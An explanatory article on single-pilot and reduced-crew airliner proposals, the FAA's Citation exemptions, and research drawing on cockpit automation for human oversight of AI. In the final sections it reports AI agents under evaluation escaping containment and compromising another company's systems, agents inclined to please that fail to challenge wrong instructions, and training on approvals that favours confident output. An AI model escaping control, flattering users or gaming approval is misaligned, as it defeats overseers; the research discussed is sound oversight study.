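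Workload varied greatly between crews and could be high during a complicated system failure. Pilots considered a working autopilot essential for handling such a failure alone. In the medical emergency, those who called their colleague back early had an easier time than those who waited. A lone pilot therefore has to recognise that a situation is becoming too much to handle while it still seems manageable. The crews at Strasbourg and San Francisco recognised their trouble too late, even with two and three pilots in the cockpit respectively.

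The most obvious obstacle is that the lone pilot could not leave the seat. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet visits, less than the other pilot's 150-minute rest period. If the pilot at the controls cannot wait, a colleague who may have just woken up has to fly the aircraft alone.

### What "cannot be demonstrated" means

Rutten and colleagues concluded that a level of safety equivalent to two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". They found that the second pilot does several jobs for which nobody had yet shown them an adequate replacement, but they did not show that eMCO would cause a particular number of accidents. Manufacturers had told them that new aircraft would monitor the pilot and help with briefings and failures, but had not given details, so the researchers could not judge whether these systems would work.

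A cockpit designed for one pilot could therefore still pass the same test. EASA leaves this possibility open on its project page by limiting the conclusion to current cockpit designs. It wants a future "Smart Cockpit" to reduce workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and deal with security threats. The equipment would first have to prove useful on ordinary two-pilot flights, and EASA has redirected its rulemaking to that task.

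It is sensible to test drowsiness-detection cameras before removing the second pilot, because airlines can spend years checking whether a camera notices a drowsy pilot as reliably as a colleague does. But two-pilot flights can't show how people behave after two hours alone in a cockpit. That would eventually need a separate test, with far more pilots than the 2025 experiments had.

### One pilot for the whole flight

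SiPO would remove the sleeping colleague as well. Rutten and colleagues sort the proposals by what would replace the second pilot.

| Replacement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as in today's small single-pilot aircraft | Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft than for airliners |
| Someone else on board, such as a flight attendant or a travelling pilot | A trained person has to be on every flight and stay in practice |
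| Automation | It must be able to fly and land the aircraft without help |
| A ground operator who watches several flights | The radio link must be secure and reliable, and the operator may suddenly go from boredom to heavy work |
| A ground operator for each flight | The airline still employs two pilots, who now find it harder to communicate |

The medical limits for airline pilots assume a two-pilot crew. The "1% rule" allows a pilot up to a 1% chance of sudden incapacitation in a year, which over 8,760 hours is roughly one in a million per hour. If a tenth of the flying time is critical, and the other pilot fails to take over safely once in every hundred cases, the risk of a fatal accident is 0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a billion per flying hour. With no backup of any kind, every incapacitation would end in a crash, and the risk would be one in a million per flying hour, a thousand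 times higher.

American records from 1980 to 1989 support the assumption that a second pilot can take over. Scheduled airlines had 51 pilot incapacitations, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 incapacitations, with 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights.

Partial incapacitation seems to be much more common. In the survey for the EASA study, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flying hours, or once or twice a year for someone who flies 800 hours a year. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include a lot of ordinary tiredness. Pilots who were worried about the proposals may also have been more likely to reply. Even if the true rate is a tenth of that, a monitoring system would encounter tired or unwell pilots far more often than unconscious ones, and tiredness and illness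 are harder to detect than unconsciousness.

Some small aircraft already have an emergency system that can land them without a pilot. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it starts itself when it detects that the pilot is no longer flying. Other systems make the aircraft descend after a loss of cabin pressure, or guide the pilot of a single-engine aircraft to an airfield within reach if the engine fails. These systems go well beyond the Trident's automatic landings of the 1960s, which a crew set up and monitored.

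Emergency landing systems are easy to justify on an aircraft with one pilot. If that pilot collapses, the passengers probably can't land it, so even a system that sometimes failed would save lives. On an airliner with two pilots, the second pilot can nearly always land if the first collapses. A manufacturer who wanted to replace the second pilot with an automatic system would have to show that the system was about as dependable, including during takeoff and just before touchdown, when there is almost no time for a handover.

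An airliner that could do all this could fly itself. Rutten and colleagues thought the pilot's remaining value would be in making decisions when something unforeseen happened. Bainbridge had warned about a similar job in 1983, but under SiPO the pilot would also have nobody else to ask.

### The campaign for two pilots

Pilots' unions took their case to ICAO's 2025 Assembly. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, an information paper from the international federations of airline pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), quotes the EASA study's conclusion and calls for automation that helps two pilots instead of replacing one. It also argues that new pilots learn much of their trade by sitting beside experienced ones, and would do less of that if one of the two slept during the cruise. The EASA study hardly addressed this point.

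The federations go beyond the evidence when they doubt that the risks of flying with one pilot could ever be managed. The EASA study supports them about current cockpits, but it did not test future ones. The evidence better supports their concerns about rest. The pilot left alone in the simulator was often very tired, although manufacturers present eMCO as a way to give pilots more sleep. Neither the federations nor the researchers could say whether crews would finish a flight better rested overall.

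In October 2024 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), whose member unions represent nearly 16.5 million people, voted to oppose any cut in crew size. In December 2026 it joined Safety Starts with 2, a campaign led by the Air Line Pilots Association and IFALPA. The ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes Sara Nelson, who heads both its aviation section and an American flight attendants' union, as calling the idea "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". The unions also have jobs to protect. If two pilots replaced three on a long-haul route, a third of the pilot jobs on that route would disappear. Airlines and manufacturers stand to gain from the same change, so whether it is safe can't be judged from either side's motives.

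The subject was also awkward for EASA. Ferraiuolo (2025) reports in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that in September 2023 the agency asked the researchers to stop updating the project's website and not to open a LinkedIn account. EASA also decided that they should stay away from public conferences. The researchers focused instead on private consultation with a group that included pilots' associations, Airbus, Dassault and Embraer.

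Manufacturers can fairly reply that the study evaluated their idea in cockpits not designed for it. They can also point to the good safety record of airliners without a flight engineer. But in 1981 the presidential task force could examine the systems that would take over the engineer's work, whereas the researchers in 2025 were still waiting for details. Removing the flight engineer also left two pilots who could check each other, while during an eMCO rest period nobody would be checking the pilot at the controls.

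### The Citation exemptions

In the United States, regulators were meanwhile withdrawing permission to fly some older Cessna Citation business jets with one pilot. The dispute concerns crew size and training, not automation in airliners, but it shows how hard it can be to judge the safety of a reduced crew from accident records, even after decades of flying.

Cessna built closely related Citation jets under two sets of American design rules. Those certified under Part 23, for small aircraft, can fly with one pilot if they have the right equipment, while those certified under Part 25, for transport aircraft, need two. In 1984 the FAA gave Cessna an exemption that allowed single-pilot flights in the Part 25 jets. It reasoned that no data showed single-pilot flying in the Part 23 jets to be less safe than two-pilot flying in the Part 25 jets. EASA later applied the opposite burden of proof to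 eMCO, counting a lack of evidence against the smaller crew.

The FAA later granted exemptions to training companies, which taught pilots to fly these jets alone and endorsed their logbooks. Pilots relied on the company's exemption to fly alone legally. If the company lost it, a pilot might not find out and could go on flying alone illegally.

The FAA began a detailed review in 2024 after learning that some companies were training pilots under other companies' exemptions. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) describes incomplete records, flight training on ground devices that the exemptions did not allow, and falsified checks. Of the 14 providers that held exemptions under the general pilot-licensing rules, 13 lost them or failed to get an extension because they had broken the conditions or had not answered the FAA's questions. In September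 2026 the agency announced that it would end the exemptions altogether, after more than 40 years.

The notice also cites 18 years of accidents. Among Citations flown by one pilot, Part 25 models had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as Part 23 models. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, described the evidence differently in October. He said the accident record for exempted single-pilot flights was more than twice that for two-pilot flights, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). The published comparison can't support that statement because it includes no two-pilot flights.

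The FAA also compared accidents per aircraft instead of per flying hour. If the Part 25 jets flew twice as much as the other group, the two accident rates per hour would be the same, and if they flew less, the gap would be wider than the FAA reported. The two groups also differ in age and design, and many of the exempted pilots may have had poor training. The figures are a reason for concern about these flights, but they do not show how much a second pilot would have helped. The proven violations are a much stronger reason for the FAA's decision, since the agency had allowed single-pilot flying only if pilots were properly trained and checked.

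The notice mentions two fatal Citation crashes in 2025, which investigators were still examining. In May, a crash near San Diego killed six people on board. The pilot had received an improper check six months earlier. In December, a crash at Statesville, North Carolina, killed all seven on board. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that only one person on the Statesville flight was qualified to command the aircraft, and that that pilot's son, who held a private pilot certificate, was not qualified to serve as the second pilot.

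The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) and an owners' group, Citation Jet Pilots, complained that operators had received no direct notice. The owners' group filed freedom-of-information requests for the FAA's data. According to Ryan's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* (2026), the two organisations also asked for a delay and a joint working group. They have a good case for seeing the data, because figures for flying hours and crew sizes would let anyone make the comparison Bedford described.

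In October Bedford conceded the agency might have worked better with the industry and said talks could continue. The NBAA suggested combining extra training with a supplemental type certificate, an approval for modifying an existing aircraft. Bedford was interested but insisted on "at least an equivalent level of safety" (Ryan, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, 2026), and the FAA announced no change of policy. A certificate would at least attach the permission to a particular aircraft with known equipment, rather than to a training company that has no further contact with the pilot.

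### AI in the cockpit

EASA is also writing rules for artificial intelligence, which could eventually perform some of a second pilot's functions. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, contains general standards for AI that assists people or works alongside them. A planned second proposal would apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA extended its separate concept paper on AI to cover more advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

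Current cockpit projects are more modest. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September. Kairós Aeroespacial designed it to help crews organise information, compare options and see what they are unsure of, and says the pilot remains the decision-maker. The name echoes FORDEC, a decision checklist that many airline crews use: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. The A350 crew in the EASA study used FORDEC to correct the wrong choice of airport.

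Such an aid might have caught that mistake while the pilot was still alone. It might also have recommended the wrong airport, with no colleague there to object. Researchers could test an AI aid much as Mosier and colleagues tested older automation, by planting errors in both the pilot's information and the aid's advice. They could then compare a lone pilot who has the aid with a crew of two.

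## What researchers draw from the cockpit for delegation to AI

In software, medicine and many offices, people now have to check work done by AI systems, much as pilots have to check the FMS. In 2025 and 2026 several groups of researchers looked to the history of the cockpit for evidence of how checking affects the people who do it. The evidence from aviation supports some of their arguments much better than others.

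### A better checker and a weaker reserve

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) makes the most precise of these arguments. It describes an organisation whose staff review changes to important software with the help of an automated checker. When the checker breaks down, the staff have to find errors without it. Their skill fades without practice, but practising without the checker slows their work, so the organisation decides how much practice to give them.

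Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation takes away the practice operators need for emergencies. Gan and Gan add a reason why a sensible employer might let this happen. In their model, the total information from people and the checker is 0.25 + K + C, where 0.25 is what untrained people could see for themselves, K is the staff's trained skill, and C is the quality of the checker, measured on the same scale as K. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good work, the share of errors they catch is Φ(√(0.25 + K + C) − 1.645), where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve below a given value.

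This curve flattens near the top, so extra skill adds less to detection when the checker is good. For staff with a skill of 0.48, one more unit of skill raises detection from 53% to 64% with the weakest checker in the model (C = 2.25). With the strongest (C = 16), it raises detection from 99.3% to 99.5%, which hardly justifies paying for practice. The table shows where three organisations end up after a long period without a breakdown.

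| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill (K) | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model, not from real reviewers, and they depend on the costs and the rate of forgetting that Gan and Gan assumed. In the model, nobody is careless, and the organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error. Over a long run of working periods and breakdowns, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strongest checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During breakdowns alone, however, it misses 41.3% with the strongest and 23.0% with the weakest. Keeping average costs low may not achieve a given standard during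 breakdowns, so an organisation that wants to guarantee one has to set it separately.

The staff in the model recover much of their skill within ten periods because retraining starts at once, but a flight crew cannot retrain during an emergency. Air France 447 hit the water less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected, so the column for the first moment of failure is the relevant one for a cockpit. In a similar argument, Gan and Gan calculate that if a team needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period and has to wait four periods for new training to take effect, it must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

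### How well the model fits a cockpit

Wiener and Curry distinguished automating control from automating monitoring, and Gan and Gan model the second. The closest equivalents on an airliner are the ground proximity warning and the screens that list faults. Casner's 747 pilots, who struggled to diagnose faults when the usual warnings were disabled, are a fair parallel. But most of the aviation evidence in the paper concerns flying by hand, a skill that contributes little while the autopilot is on. Gan and Gan acknowledge that if human skill matters only after a failure, a better tool does not by itself make that skill less valuable.

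Hand flying fits more easily into the model in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), which separates an AI system's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). In the simplest version, an employer keeps workers involved only as a backup, and has less reason to do so as the AI becomes more reliable. Autopilots seldom fail, so by this reasoning an airline has little incentive to pay for hand-flying practice. The incentive can grow if workers are free to leave for jobs that teach them more.

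Gan and Gan cite the FAA's 2013 alert, the simulator studies of recent practice and the 2016 audit, but say that none of it isolates the link they care about between a change in practice and a later change in ability. They also describe the FAA as responding to a loss of skill, but the alert did not document one. The audit supports their argument better, since it found that the FAA did not know how much pilots flew by hand. An organisation in that position could not tell which row of the table it was in.

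### Agents and the people who approve their actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using other software, and may ask its user to approve some of the steps. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the idea of a "human in the loop" partly to aviation, where the person's job was to prevent unintended harm. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", so this arrangement defeats itself when used with agents.

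Part of their case is about attention. The user of an agent has to finish a task while guarding against the agent's mistakes. Plans, commands and results appear faster than anyone can read them, and a user who has approved one request after another stops looking closely. The cockpit research supports this well, since Parasuraman's volunteers missed most of the failures of an automatic monitor with constant reliability within a single session, too soon for any loss of skill to explain it.

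The evidence that using AI does lasting damage to people's thinking is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on a study that recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with a language model. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call that study suggestive at most, because it had only 54 participants and a published comment has since documented problems in its analysis. They also point out that earlier tools did not always do the harm people feared. In reviews covering dozens of classroom studies, calculators improved students' problem-solving.

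Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could arise because developers often use people's approval to train AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more of it, and the users will then find even less to question. The researchers have not observed a complete loop. A conventional autopilot does not pose this danger, because it does not change its displays according to what pilots let pass.

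Their remedies include having users write down their own view before they see the agent's, rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, and planting known errors in the agent's output. A reviewer who misses a planted error might get a break, a different task or more training. They also want to teach people to recognise their own biases and lapses of attention. Training airline crews made no measurable difference in Mosier's experiments, which is a reason to expect little from that. Planted errors would at least show whether a reviewer was still catching mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could turn such tests into surveillance, a problem airlines have already faced with the data they record on hand flying.

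### Work that keeps people in practice

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) suggests that a system that divides work between people and AI should sometimes give a person a task it would otherwise give to a machine, solely to maintain the person's skill. The paper accepts that this would introduce "minor inefficiencies". The FAA has recommended much the same to airlines since 2013, apparently with little effect. Software that assigns tasks could do better than a voluntary recommendation, because it could reserve a fixed share of the work for people and record whether they did it.

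Tomašev and colleagues also worry about newcomers, who often build expertise through the narrow, repetitive tasks that employers are likely to hand to AI first. They propose giving junior staff tasks at the edge of their ability, with AI help that shrinks as they improve. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, would make new staff show they can do the work by hand before getting certain AI tools, much as Airbus has A350 trainees fly by hand first. They would also rotate staff through jobs with little automation.

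Hasan and colleagues cite aviation as a model, saying the industry turned to simulators when pilots' hands-on skills declined. The industry's response was less thorough than this suggests, as the 2016 audit of airline training showed.

Experiments with learners partly support the concern about newcomers. Hasan and colleagues describe one in which students who practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did worse in a later exam without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which programmers who used AI while learning a new software library gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code unaided. These learners failed to acquire a skill, which is a different problem from losing one. The Air France co-pilots were in a similar position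 because they had never practised hand flying at cruising altitude.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Medicine offers a closer test of whether experienced professionals lose a skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

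Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers, quoted in The Hospitalist, said that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even very skilled doctors are vulnerable, but a centre's detection rate will tend to drop after three unusually good months anyway.

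Margondai and colleagues collect the main objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or a longer trend could have contributed. The fall persisted after statistical adjustment, but adjustment cannot correct for unrecorded differences.

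A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
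|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. The trial followed the same people over time, which the main studies of airline pilots did not do, but it could still have missed a moderate loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a true fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also counted polyps by size, while the Polish study counted adenomas. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study comparing six doctors, suggests a benefit for beginners. It reported that training with AI improved their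 later work.

It is therefore unclear whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at finding growths unaided. Margondai and colleagues call aviation the best-established template for this kind of skill loss, but they rely heavily on Casner's study of 16 pilots, whom nobody had tested earlier in their careers.

### Normalization of deviance

Other researchers look at organisations instead of individual skill. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalization of deviance" in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that people depart from a safety norm, no disaster follows, and after enough repetitions they regard the departure as normal. Engineers had documented erosion of the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each flight that came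 back safely made the next one easier to approve, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. In Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe.

Barkett and colleagues name four conditions that encourage this drift: pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, organisational structures that keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and regulators who grow too close to the industry. They argue that all four are present in AI companies and use the 737 MAX as one of their historical cases.

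Most of the history of cockpit automation does not fit Vaughan's idea of normalized deviance. The regulator approved the Trident's automatic landings, and a presidential task force examined the two-pilot crew before the new Boeings entered service. At cruising height, the rules that allow closer spacing between aircraft require an autopilot. In each case the authorities changed the norm openly, and automation often made flying safer, as the record on loss of control suggests. The decline in hand-flying practice is also better described as a side effect that nobody decided on and hardly anyone measured than as normalized deviance. The engineers Vaughan studied had a record of damaged seals and came to accept the damage, whereas the FAA had no comparable record of hand flying.

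The 737 MAX fits in part, since the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing, and Boeing had tolerated a faulty sensor alert on most of the fleet. But Boeing gave MCAS more power before any airline had flown the aircraft, so the system did not come to seem normal through years of harmless use. The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, though too late, and an earlier Lion Air crew had used them successfully, so Barkett and colleagues oversimplify when they write that the pilots on both crashed flights were unable to override the system.

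The loss of airspeed readings before Air France 447 is a closer match. After a run of similar failures that all ended in safe landings, the airline, Airbus and the authorities still trusted a procedure that crews were not using, although Air France had begun to replace the probes.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, so their examples cannot show how often drift of this kind ends in disaster. They also accept that what they see at AI companies is consistent with normalization but does not prove it. They suggest testing for it by checking whether a company revises its safety policies in response to new knowledge about safety or to a competitor's moves.

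### Where airliners and AI systems differ

Pilots still lost track of what an airliner's autopilot was doing, even though it has a fixed set of modes that its manufacturer needs approval to change. Hasan and colleagues note that a language model handles a far wider range of tasks through one simple interface, and that an update can change its behaviour in unexpected ways. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers cannot list in advance everything an agent might do. An overseer's knowledge of where an AI system tends to fail may therefore go out of date much faster than a pilot's knowledge of an autopilot.

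Aviation also learns from its failures in public. Barkett and colleagues cite as examples the NTSB, which is independent of both the FAA and the industry, and the confidential scheme through which pilots report incidents. AI has no institutions of comparable standing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and compromised another company's systems, and the report that Barkett and colleagues cite came from OpenAI itself. Barkett and colleagues also expect AI failures to be harder to trace, since an engineer can inspect a damaged seal, while it is often unclear whether an AI system's odd behaviour is a fault.

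Other differences make the overseer's job easier than the pilot's. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation can often delay a decision or suspend a service, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Testing people may also be cheaper, because a software reviewer needs only a set of changes, some with planted errors, while a pilot needs a full simulator. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would give a usable estimate of how well people detect errors without their checker, but not one precise enough to show a small decline from one period to the next. The test must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

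Ideas about authority in the cockpit carry over fairly directly to AI delegation. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank can keep a junior crew member from speaking up. They think an AI agent inclined to please may likewise fail to challenge a mistaken instruction. They also warn against keeping people in the process merely to take the blame for outcomes they cannot control. Rogers had complained similarly that captains answered for aircraft whose limits they could not override.

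The comparison is weakest where the AI is better at the task than the person overseeing it. People flew without autopilots for decades, so practice can preserve a pilot's ability to take over from one. Margondai and colleagues report that AI has passed expert baselines in graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Practising without the AI will not be enough to prepare overseers to judge work they could never have done themselves. Bainbridge pointed out the same difficulty in 1983.

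When the Trident airliner landed in fog, the backup for a failed autopilot was another autopilot. Gan and Gan accept that a second checker can reduce the human skill an organisation needs to keep in reserve when it delegates work to AI. But they warn that a reviewer and a second AI model may rely on the same wrong reference material, in which case their agreement would be little evidence that the work is correct.
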